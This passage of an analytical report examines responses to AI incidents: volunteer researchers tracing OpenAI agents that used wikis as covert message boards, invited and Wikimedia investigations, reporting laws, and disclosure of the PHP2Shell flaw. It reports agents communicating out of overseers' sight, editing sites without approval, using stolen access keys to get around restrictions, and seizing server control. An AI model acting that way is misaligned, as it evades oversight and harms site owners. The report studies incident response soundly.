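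Cost is another reason. SB 53's preamble states an intention to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the duties OpenAI proposed could become a "moat" protecting large companies from new competitors, though he also thought the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Most of the costs he listed, such as staff, monitoring technology and review committees, come from watching models during development. Sending a short notice about something a company has already found is much cheaper, so the cost argument is stronger against OpenAI's monitoring proposal than against wider reporting.

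Confidentiality is a more serious concern, because an early report may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed, and a government office that collects such reports becomes a target for hackers. For this reason, SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law, and Cal OES will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027. Secrecy makes companies more willing to report, but it also keeps useful warnings from other possible victims.

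A badly designed reporting duty can make companies less careful. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law requires companies to report only what their risk assessments reveal, and sets no minimum standard for those assessments, companies have a reason to do them badly or not at all. Anthropic found the January intrusion because it searched its past records. A law that punished companies for what they found in such searches would discourage further searches.

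Arnold and Llerena nonetheless favor broad triggers. They would require reports of any incident that is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in a dangerous field, or exposes a security failure. Their main argument is hard to answer. A government wants reports so that it can find out whether an incident shows deception or increased risk, but under SB 53 a developer has to report only after establishing those things. If a law covers only mass casualties and enormous damage, officials will mostly receive reports of events they would have heard of anyway.

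Arnold and Llerena would manage the volume of reports by varying the duty to report with the severity of the incident. A few incidents would require immediate contact with law enforcement. For many others, a company could send a simple notice and add details once responders had finished, or when officials asked. Less serious incidents could go into periodic summaries. This seems better than one narrow trigger, since a short notice takes little effort and still lets officials follow up. It works only if someone has the authority and expertise to do so. They accept that reports left in a state agency with limited powers would impose most of the burden of reporting with little of the benefit, so they also want investigative powers and wider sharing among governments.

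Matias and Zhang object to another limit of these laws, which is that they cover only the largest developers. In a memo responding to New York's regulation, they call for independent reporting on open models and on agents generally. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and about half of the agents people downloaded were designed to operate in unconstrained environments. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require frontier developers to report incidents involving their less powerful models, and it doesn't require a business that only runs someone else's agent to report anything.

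## Independent researchers and other self-organized responders

No US law required OpenAI to tell the public about its agents on the German wiki. The public learned about them from four people who had decided on their own initiative to search the internet for stray AI agents. Others joined the search within hours. Disaster researchers have studied both how groups form around neglected problems and why crowds then converge on them.

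### When emergent groups form

*Emergent Citizen Groups and Emergency Management* (1985), by Robert Stallings and E. L. Quarantelli, is about private citizens who work together on a disaster-related problem but have not become a permanent organization. During an emergency, some of these groups assess damage, some do practical work such as search and rescue, and some try to coordinate everyone else. Stallings and Quarantelli thought officials could not stop such groups from forming and should expect to work with them.

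The research suggests that three conditions make a new group likely:

- **An unmet need.** Someone has to believe that nobody is dealing with an urgent problem. Thomas Forrest's *Group Emergence in Disasters* (1978) and a later review by Thomas Drabek and David McEntire, *Emergent Phenomena and the Sociology of Disaster* (2003), both connect emergence with demands that existing organizations are not meeting. The belief can be enough even when it is wrong, because volunteers can't always see an agency that is already at work.
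- **Existing ties.** Members often know one another from work, church or the neighborhood, so they don't have to build trust from nothing.
- **Something to work with.** This can be a boat or a telephone line, but also information or a skill. More than half of Saunders's emergent groups started with resources.

In June, the moderator of the German wiki could see the evidence and a mess that needed cleaning up. But the posts looked like spam, and a volunteer on a half-abandoned site probably didn't know anyone who could have recognized a developer's test agents. By late August, the Hugging Face intrusion had given AI safety researchers a reason to suspect other cases. They also had colleagues to help them search, and the page histories were still public.

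### Convergence and its costs

Convergence is the movement of people, information and material toward the scene of an emergency, whether or not anyone has asked for them. Charles Fritz and J. H. Mathewson described all three kinds in *Convergence Behavior in Disasters* (1957). Calls and inquiries can jam a town's telephone lines. The town usually receives far more donated food, clothing and equipment than it needs. Much of it is useless, and sorting it takes workers away from other jobs.

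Fritz and Mathewson also divided the people by motive. Returnees come to check on their property, the anxious to find relatives, helpers to be useful, the curious to look, and exploiters to steal or make money. James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf studied New York after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and added two more groups in *Reconsidering Convergence and Converger Legitimacy* (2003): supporters, who cheered on the rescue workers, and mourners. They also looked at who got past the barriers around the site. Officials had to judge whose presence was legitimate, and a person with a useful skill but no credentials could have trouble getting in.

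People can respond to a software incident remotely. A helper can download a copy of the evidence from another continent, and a returnee is a site owner who goes back through old logs. Barriers to access still matter. Anyone could read the German wiki, but only people OpenAI admitted could read the records on its own machines.

Online convergence also causes problems, many of them for small sites. In the comments on *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the four researchers' report, one reader asked another not to overload the affected sites with visits. Someone else wanted to record the evidence before site administrators or AI agents removed it. These concerns conflict because rushing to save copies adds to the load. Volunteers who search with AI agents also add to the automated traffic site owners already handle. Somebody must then sort the findings, much as relief workers sort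 donated clothes. Open-source maintainers have a worse version of this problem with machine-written bug reports.

### The wiki incident as a response

The response began with a volunteer deleting spam on June 2. Two weeks later, the agents' activity surged to about 13,000 edits in a week, according to Willison. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, hosts the German site DseWiki and five other affected wikis. He told Satter and Seetharaman that DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up (*OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*).

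The cleanup dealt with the posts but did not identify who was behind them. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen worked that out after the Hugging Face attack led them to ask whether other agents had left traces on the internet. They asked an AI model to suggest kinds of sites to check, then checked them. Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May* reports that Von Arx and Slade Byrd said they found the activity in late August.

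The four researchers published their findings on September 4, along with the data they had collected and a tool for browsing it. The first news report, Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, appeared the same day. The two Reuters journalists had sources inside OpenAI, so they could report what the company's staff knew, which page histories do not record. Within hours, Willison, a programmer, had converted the researchers' data into a database that anyone could search in a web browser.

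Wiedermann-Moeller, the German researcher who later found the May probing of Hugging Face, was just as quick. He told Axios that he gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it look elsewhere for the same odd usernames and repeated phrases (*Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026). He belongs to Swarmchasers, a group on the chat service Discord, whose members said they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. A reader of the original report had also announced a Discord server for the investigation, saying that nobody else seemed to have set one up. That reason matches the first condition for emergence almost exactly, though the server may or may not have been the one Swarmchasers uses.

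By September 9, Satter and Seetharaman had reviewed findings from six investigators or groups. The counts of additional sites varied:

| Investigator | Additional sites |
|---|---|
| Kenneth DeGraff, software developer and former congressional aide | At least 10 |
| Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI | 18 |
| Von Arx's group, counting all the finds it considered credible | 23 |

The lists overlapped, and everyone the journalists spoke to agreed on more than ten sites. Three of the six sets of findings had appeared on social media, and the investigators had shared the other three privately with Reuters. The news agency therefore did some of the work of a coordinating group by comparing the lists, looking for sites they had in common, and asking the site owners and OpenAI about them. It could not verify every claim or make OpenAI answer.

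OpenAI acknowledged on September 5 that its agents had used wiki sites as impromptu message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). This confirmed who had run the agents on DseWiki, which outsiders had only been able to infer, but not who had run them on most of the other sites. Four days later, Leitner said the company had still not contacted him, although journalists could easily find his name.

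### What OpenAI had known

OpenAI's statement left out when the company learned about the wiki. Visits to the wiki from addresses linked to the company suggest that someone there knew by June 22. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Both accounts could be true if the staff who stopped the agents in June did not tell more senior people until later.

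Four people also told Reuters that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to examine the broader pattern and had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI said claims that its legal team had discouraged an investigation were false. Willison, who quotes these passages, points out that the denial is narrow. It does not address resistance from anyone else or the charge that the company kept the incident to itself.

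OpenAI had at least two good opportunities to disclose the incident before the researchers did, but neither its August 26 technical report nor its August 31 reply to Congress mentioned the wiki. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that one of the questions from Congress fairly clearly covered such cases, and he calls the omission a cover-up.

That judgment overlooks OpenAI's August conference talk, in which, as METR noted, the company said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training from May onward. OpenAI had therefore disclosed the general behavior, but not that one of the boards was on a stranger's website. "Cover-up" implies an intention that the public evidence can't establish. Still, the omission mattered a great deal to the people running the affected sites, who couldn't have known from the talk that they should check anything.

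OpenAI may have told regulators about the wiki before it told the public. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received an incident report but would not say when (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*). If the report arrived before September 4, OpenAI had considered the incident serious enough to report to the Commission while the wiki's host still knew nothing about its source.

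According to Mowshowitz, Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face hack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. That is less certain, since OpenAI resumed testing despite its own warnings. Disclosure would more plausibly have shortened the response. If Hugging Face's staff had read in June about a developer's agents swarming over a wiki, they would have had a reason to ask the developers first.

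### The Wikimedia Foundation's search

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, responded to the September reports by investigating its own sites. Its findings came out on October 5, a month after the first report. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Foundation Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) describes three kinds of activity by agents that the foundation believes OpenAI operated:

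- The agents edited Wikimedia's wikis without the approval that its rules require for bots. Almost all the edits were tests in practice areas that general readers don't see, but a few changed the settings of a citation tool in a way the foundation considered potentially malicious.
- They tried to compromise a public note-taking tool and failed. Other agents used the tool for notes about their tasks, though this apparently did not lead to coordination.
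- They made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of data queries. This traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of one service in May.

The foundation found no evidence that agents had coordinated on its systems or compromised them. This finding is useful because Wikipedia would be an obvious place for agents to leave messages, and outsiders could not have ruled that out from public pages alone. The foundation also published its list of edits, so others can check the first finding. The traffic figures are harder for others to check because they depend on the foundation's internal records.

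After a month of work, the foundation, which has its own security team, wrote only that it "believes" OpenAI ran the agents. OpenAI could have confirmed or corrected the attribution by checking its logs, but it did not respond to questions from Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*.

### An investigation by invitation

METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack under an agreement with OpenAI. METR had published a proposal for investigations of this kind on July 28 and reached the agreement the next day. Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who was on contract to METR.

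OpenAI at first planned for the three researchers to spend two days on its premises. After they questioned how it had assembled the data and pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They started with about 285 transcripts of agents' work and ended with about 1,300. As the extra visits show, invited researchers can gain leverage by listing in a draft what is missing. The company must then choose between supplying it and having the report published with obvious gaps.

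The other terms were as follows:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Money | METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 |
| Dates | OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13 |
| Questions | The parties agreed on seven. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed |
| Access | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied, and conversations with nine of its researchers; no direct access to its infrastructure, and no use of the main model involved |
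| Quotation | OpenAI allowed 30 excerpts of the models' raw reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, except the broad scope and terms of the investigation |

METR's report opens with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. This is a sensible safeguard. Readers can't see what OpenAI removed, but the investigators have told them whether it mattered and would damage their own reputation by lying about it.

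Refusing payment removed one source of pressure, but METR still depends on good relations with the companies it studies. In a footnote, the investigators acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions. Their admission supports Krueger's complaint about access that depends on a company's goodwill.

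### What each inquiry could find out

| Question | Outside researchers | METR and Redwood | Wikimedia Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did agents leave traces? | Any public site that someone thought to check | Mainly the records OpenAI supplied | Its own sites, including internal records |
| Who ran them? | An inference from usernames, addresses and repeated text, until OpenAI confirmed it | Not in doubt | A belief, without confirmation |
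| Why did they do it? | A guess from the messages they left | Their recorded reasoning, with some gaps | Little evidence |
| What did OpenAI know, and when? | An inference from visits to the wiki | Outside the agreed scope | No evidence |

The wiki activity had mostly stopped by June 22, four days before METR's period began, so the investigators had no mandate to examine it. OpenAI said it had chosen June 26 as the start date because a model first gained administrative control of the server at the center of the incident that day, which is a reasonable place to start an account of the Hugging Face attack. The agreement excluded the question of whether the behavior belonged to a broader pattern.

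Several OpenAI researchers told the invited investigators that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May, according to another footnote in METR's report. METR published this on August 26, at about the time Von Arx's group was finding one of those boards. The investigators could not follow up on this clue under their agreement, and Von Arx's group, which was free to search, did not have it.

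Outsiders could not have read the agents' reasoning or discovered the faked records that later mattered to the argument over California's reporting law. They also could not search places that leave no public trace, such as private servers. Their list of affected sites is therefore a minimum, as Von Arx cautioned.

An invited team could investigate more of this if it chose which period to examine and could follow leads outside it. The company would presumably resist, since an open-ended inquiry might uncover incidents it had not planned to discuss. It could redact trade secrets, as OpenAI did, and still let the team choose the period.

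### Whether these groups were emergent

Swarmchasers fits the definition of an emergent group well, and its members could work with the published data before they had a recognized role.

The four original researchers are harder to classify. Von Arx's role as chief executive of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale suggests an existing organization doing unusual work. But Slade Byrd is a researcher and former trader, and Larsen is known for co-writing *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of AI development. The four were an emergent group only if they came together for the search.

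The four are also unusual because they organized before they discovered the incident they are known for. They came together because of the Hugging Face intrusion and were already a working group when the wiki incident became public. Disaster researchers usually assume that people organize after they see the damage. In Kreps's terms, the four had activities and resources before they had a domain. They acquired the domain in the week after the wiki incident became public, as journalists brought them other people's findings and OpenAI confirmed the central one.

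METR, with one contractor added, was an extending organization rather than an emergent group. Its team followed something close to the textbook sequence, agreeing on the questions before receiving the data. A group that first agrees on its domain knows what it is entitled to ask, while one that starts with evidence can investigate whatever it finds there.

### Errors and publicity

A common worry about volunteers is that they will get things wrong, and the wiki case produced plenty of errors. Many of the clearest came from people and systems repeating the story:

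- An AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) placed the event in spring 2024. A second entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), had it starting in May 2023. Both were wrong, since it started in May 2026.
- Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, wrote that nobody had noticed until late August, but the same article describes moderators deleting the agents' pages in June.
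- Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, moved the July attack on Hugging Face to August.

The volunteers' weak point was attribution. Axios reported that most of the sites on the Swarmchasers' list had only a handful of posts, that nobody had independently confirmed much of the list, and that the volunteers could not trace most of the new sites to any company. Strange posts may also come from an agent that someone told to write them. Earlier in 2026, after Wikipedia's editors banned an AI agent, the agent protested publicly, apparently on its own initiative. Its owner later admitted that he "might have suggested" it write about the experience, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook*. A volunteer who found only the posts could easily have thought they were the start of a control incident.

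Access to a company's records does not prevent mistakes either. METR's investigators had too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One of these agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. They could not rule out that the model had misled them. Outsiders can recheck the wiki researchers' work against the published data, but not METR's, because the transcripts are not public.

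Publicity is a related concern. People who publish an alarming forecast have something to gain from alarming discoveries, and a Reuters exclusive gets more attention than a private email to a company. OpenAI complained that it could not respond properly to the findings because Reuters and the researchers had refused to let it see the report before publication.

The complaint is partly justified. With early notice, OpenAI could have corrected factual errors, and researchers normally give a company time to repair a software flaw. But the agents had stopped posting two months earlier, so there was little left to repair, and OpenAI had already had those two months to speak. The site owners had a better claim to early notice.

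The researchers also played down some of their findings. DeGraff discovered that agents had used other people's exposed access keys to query an FBI website of public crime statistics. A story linking rogue AI to the FBI would have attracted attention, but the researchers told Nolan that the agents "did not hack a private FBI database" and had only got around restrictions on automated access. This does little to suggest that the researchers were seeking publicity. Their motives are hard to establish, but critics can test the claims against the published data without knowing them.

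### Leaked hazards

Publishing evidence can also spread the methods it documents. The researchers released the agents' messages in bulk, including advice on getting around restrictions. They seem to have taken at least one precaution, since a reader noticed that their website rejected requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers, which would make it harder for those companies' models to read the messages. The reader wanted to discuss the findings with a model and disliked the precedent of concealing information from AI systems.

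Withholding evidence of an incident doesn't reliably keep outsiders from finding it. After the Hugging Face attack, the companies tried to remove its remnants from public view. *Public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace AI attack* describes how an outsider found a copy of some of the code using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The author judged that the code was no longer dangerous, and was surprised that the companies had not asked an AI to check their cleanup. The outsider meant well and did a service by finding the gap, but someone with worse intentions could have found it too.

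The wiki data were relatively harmless because much of them had been on public pages for months, so these cases don't show that publishing everything is safe. A working access key or an unrepaired flaw would be more dangerous to publish, and researchers should tell its owner before they tell anyone else. For most of the wiki material, researchers could have published counts, dates and a list of sites first, then released the full messages after the owners had had time to check their systems. This would have delayed people like Wiedermann-Moeller, who needed the full messages to find more sites.

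### Unpaid labor

The work of responding is unevenly distributed. DseWiki's operator spent hours deleting posts from a site that hardly anyone used. The owners of the other obscure sites, including a wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008, did not answer Reuters' messages, and some may not know that agents were ever on their sites. Even the Wikimedia Foundation, which has security staff, complained about the effort its investigation took and said that the burden "is falling onto everyone else, including smaller organizations".

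According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing 50 petabytes of its own records for unintended agent activity. METR's investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days. Volunteers can't match either sum, and they don't need to when the evidence is in public text. But when the public relies on volunteers, it learns about the incidents that interest them and that they can afford to investigate. Much of the German wiki was readable, and its messages were strange enough to hold people's attention. Millions of routine requests to a data service were less interesting, and only the service's owner had the records and a reason to count them.

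A developer that paid the people investigating it could influence what they looked for. Reimbursing site owners for cleanup would be less of a problem, because cleanup requires no judgment about the company's conduct. Greig reports that senators from both parties have suggested making AI companies liable for the damage their agents cause. Liability would help site owners who know about the damage and can prove who caused it. Leitner's wikis would probably meet both conditions now, but only because researchers traced the damage for free.

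## Open-source maintainers and open-weight models

Volunteers also maintain much of the code that websites run on, but they have less control over it in an emergency than OpenAI had over its agents, which it could switch off once it knew what they were doing. The maintainers of an open-source program can fix their own copy, but they can't install the fix on anyone else's server, and they often don't know who their users are. The maker of an open-weight model is in an even worse position, because some people with copies may want the dangerous version.

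### How coordinated disclosure works

Software security has a customary procedure for flaws that no single owner can fix everywhere. Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can repair a flaw first, and the public after an agreed delay. For a widely used open-source program, it goes roughly like this:

1. The finder confirms the flaw and reports it privately to the maintainers.
2. The maintainers reproduce it, judge how serious it is and write a repair. They or another authorized body give it a CVE number, an identifier that lets everyone refer to the same flaw.
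3. Everyone who knows about it accepts an embargo, a promise to publish nothing before a set date.
4. The maintainers send the repair early to distributors, the organizations that package the program for others to install.
5. On the agreed day, the maintainers publish the flaw and the repair, and the distributors release their packages.
6. Users install the repair. Until they do, they are more exposed than before.

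Publishing a fix leaves users more exposed until they install it, because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. AI models have made this much faster. The embargo is meant to give defenders time to prepare before the fix is published.

But every party that joins an embargo is another possible source of a leak. If 100 organizations each have an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. With ten organizations, it is about 90%. Real organizations aren't equally careful, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why maintainers hesitate to warn everyone who could use a warning.

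### Log4Shell, 2021

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record what they do. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation. The Log4Shell flaw let an attacker take over a server by getting it to record a particular piece of text. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and security experts from companies, reviewed the flaw in its first report, published in July 2022.

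An engineer at Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company, reported the flaw privately to Apache on November 24, 2021. At the end of the month, the maintainers put a proposed fix in their code repository, where anyone could read it. The security company Cloudflare later found attempts to exploit the flaw dating from December 1. Working attack code appeared online on December 9, and Apache released a fixed version by December 10, 16 days after the private report. Apache released three more versions before the end of December because the first fix was incomplete and researchers kept finding related flaws.

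The last step, installing the fix, was the hardest. Log4j had no customer list, and it was often built into other products, so many organizations didn't know they were running it. One federal cabinet department told the board it had spent 33,000 hours on the response, about what 16 people work in a year. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. It also found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, though nobody was collecting reliable figures.

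Alibaba Cloud had followed the customary procedure of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers first. In December 2021, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended the company from a cybersecurity partnership for six months because it had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. A Chinese regulation in force since that September requires companies to report flaws in their products to the ministry within two days. The board worried that this requirement gives the Chinese state time to exploit flaws before anyone can repair them, and that the penalty could discourage Chinese researchers from going to maintainers first.

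Governments have reason to want early notice of flaws because they may have to protect hospitals and ministries. But a rule that sends unrepaired flaws to the state brings into the embargo a government that may also run hacking operations. Laws on AI incidents raise the same concern. A state office that receives a report of dangerous model behavior needs enough detail to act, but it rarely needs working instructions for reproducing the behavior.

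### PHP2Shell, 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. Both were more than a decade old. Researchers had found them with the help of AI models and expected attackers to use models too, but this was not an AI incident because no AI system had caused harm or broken a limit.

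The maintainers had an earlier warning. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, while fixing a different problem found by an outside audit. Nobody knew how to exploit it. The security team drafted several fixes, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking other people's extensions to the language. The team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on one, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation, a nonprofit that pays several of PHP's developers, calls the delay a "structural failure". Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that officials took no action in 2024, which is a little harsh, since they tried and failed to agree.

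The security firm Calif began an audit on July 30, 2026, under an OpenAI program that gives open-source projects access to its restricted security models. The rest went as follows, with times in UTC:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 11 | Calif reports a working attack; OpenAI independently reports the same root cause |
| August 24 to September 18 | The security firm Wiz, and then OpenAI again, report further ways to attack |
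| October 17 | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| October 20, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers begin to circulate online |
| October 21, 07:41 | Chainguard, a distributor, publishes repaired packages |
| October 21, about 14:00 | PHP publishes the repair, a day earlier than planned |
| November 19 | PHP repairs seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete PHP2Shell repair |

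The private phase lasted 71 days, more than four times as long as Log4j's, and the details stayed secret until the last few days. The finders deserve much of the credit. Dusch, who handles AI security at the PHP Foundation, described the arrangements in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026). The PHP project publishes source code, but most people get PHP in packages built by others, such as Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat or Docker, so the team had to get the fix to all of them. It had no contacts at some of the large cloud hosts, so OpenAI and Wiz approached those. Cloudflare and similar companies prepared filters to protect sites that were slow to update. The team also helped adapt the fix for versions of PHP it no longer supports.

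The PHP team was an expanding organization in the disaster researchers' sense. The maintainers were doing their usual work of writing a fix, but at the center of a network of close to 100 vendors. Nobody had given the team authority over those vendors. They cooperated because the team had the fix and because each of them would need to be included in the next embargo too.

### The broken embargo

The leak had several sources. After the CVE numbers began circulating, Calif mistakenly published a video of its working attack, and copies survived its deletion. The PHP team brought the release forward by a day but couldn't publish immediately because distributors were still building packages. According to *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026), the team announced the exact release time on October 20 and told users to prepare.

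Chainguard broke the embargo anyway, by more than six hours. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) describes the dispute. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that other vendors had confirmed attacks in the wild, and that disclosure guidelines allow early release in that case. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that the vendors had reported only unsuccessful probing. Lorenc says he notified the group immediately, but Adermann says Chainguard acted without communicating with the PHP team. Neither has said who was notified or when.

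Barnes sides with the foundation. He argues that if probing were enough to end an embargo, no embargo could last, because someone is always probing. That seems right, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) supports it. The attempts had begun on October 17, but none had been confirmed as successful by the time of the release. By publishing early, Chainguard also gave attackers a repaired copy to study while everyone else was still waiting for one.

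Lorenc did make one point that matters beyond this dispute, which is that a hint may be enough for a competent team to rediscover a flaw overnight. On October 16, a researcher told Chainguard only that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard found the same flaw using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt. If a hint is enough, an embargo has to hide the existence of a problem as well as its details. The public notice of October 20 revealed more than that hint, but the maintainers had little choice about publishing it because users needed time to prepare.

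### Was the alarm justified?

Switching their sites off was the only measure site owners could take without waiting for anyone. On the morning of October 21, CERT-EU, the security team for the EU's institutions, advised organizations that couldn't install the repair to consider taking their sites offline, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU cybersecurity team says unpatched PHP sites may need to go offline*. The repair was not yet out. Greig reported that hundreds of sites went offline that day. They included the websites of the Dutch cybersecurity agency and Oxford City Council, according to Xinhua's *Critical PHP flaws prompt shutdowns of government websites across Europe* (2026). The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

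InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes other operators spending the day on more basic questions: whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the repaired package, and how to tell that it had installed. Five years earlier, Log4j users had also had to work out whether they were running the affected software.

By October 30, a wave of website hacks had largely been averted, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026). The danger was real, since attackers had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported large-scale attacks. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

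The lack of a catastrophe doesn't show how dangerous the flaws were, because the shutdowns and hurried repairs may have prevented one. Unrepaired servers would be better evidence. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them (about 15%) openly reporting versions that the project no longer supports. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get the repair. If those machines are still unharmed in a year, the flaws were probably harder to exploit than people feared. Even then, it would have been reasonable for a government to take a website down for an afternoon in October, given what it knew.

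### The people doing the repairs

AI models have made it easy to write a report about a possible flaw, but a person still has to check it. Between July 1 and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, and it still had a backlog, according to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026). Daubois, a member of the team, writes that ruling out raw model output takes as long as confirming a real flaw.

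The team accepts reports written with AI if the sender has reproduced the problem and understands it. This rule shifts some of the checking back to senders, who until then could take up the maintainers' time with almost no effort. It can't filter out people who ignore it. Good reports about minor flaws also take attention from serious ones, and in 2024 other flaws with a clear effect had drawn attention away from the one that became PHP2Shell.

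Open-source maintainers have received help in the form of tools and money. PHP's maintainers use an OpenAI model reserved for approved defenders to test whether an attack works and to spot reports that share a cause. They also scanned PHP with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. They got access mostly through contacts at Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security. Anthropic had restricted the model in April 2026 and offered it to selected organizations under Project Glasswing so that they could find flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable model. The idea is sound as long as defenders keep that head start. But maintainers without contacts can't use the model, and scans add to the list of flaws someone has to fix.

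Money for salaries may have mattered more. In May, about three months before the urgent reports arrived, PHP Foundation (2026) announced a new security team at the foundation, paid for by a grant from Alpha-Omega. The three developers who did most of the repair were full-time employees or contractors, so they could drop their other work. Even so, their colleague Daniel Scherzer published the release at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026). EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) reported that a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages.

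The PHP Foundation asks for sponsors in nearly everything it publishes, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its own account partly undercuts the conclusion, because more staff would not have fixed a team that couldn't agree on a repair. The team has begun moving toward majority decisions, which requires no extra funding. PHP is also a famous language with a foundation behind it, while many components that large companies rely on have a single maintainer and no one to call OpenAI for them.

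### A thought experiment with an open-weight model

Log4j and PHP had no owner who could reach every copy, but their users wanted the repair. An open-weight model can have neither such an owner nor users who want a repair. Suppose a company releases a capable model, people download it two million times, and developers publish 3,000 modified versions. A researcher then discovers that, after a little cheap extra training, the model can reliably break into a control system used by many water utilities, and privately tells the company.

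| Party | First hour | First day | First week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the model | Begins to confirm the finding; can switch off any copy it runs for customers | Warns the control system's manufacturer and the main platforms | Checks its other models; holds back or changes the next release |
| Hosting platforms | Can block downloads of the original | Find exact copies and labeled derivatives | Search for renamed copies; contact registered users |
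| Cloud providers | Can switch off copies they offer as a service | Look for customers who openly run the model | Suspend customers who misuse it |
| Downstream developers | Usually know nothing yet | Find out whether their products contain the model | Limit what it can do, or replace it |
| Governments | Can do little unless someone has called them | Warn the utilities and foreign counterparts | Order domestic platforms to stop distribution; help utilities install a repair |

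Most of the first column describes what people can do, and it isn't obvious that they should do it. If a popular model vanished from every platform within an hour, people would save copies and look for the reason. Chainguard found the PHP flaw in one night from a vague tip. With two million copies already out, a few thousand more would add little risk, while a week of secrecy might let the manufacturer finish a repair. So platforms should arguably wait to remove the model until the embargo on the finding ends. For a model released that morning, it would be better to block downloads immediately, because that could still prevent most of the copies.

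How much cloud providers can help also depends on the model's size. If it needs a rack of expensive processors, most people who run it will rent them, and a provider may be able to cut off their access. But a provider that rents out bare machines often can't see what its customers run, and it shouldn't read their data without a reason. Cloud providers can do little about a model that runs on a laptop.

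Two smaller episodes suggest that the week would end with copies of the model still circulating. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on a message board full of abuse, but people who had already downloaded it could keep their copies. In 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model kept circulating.

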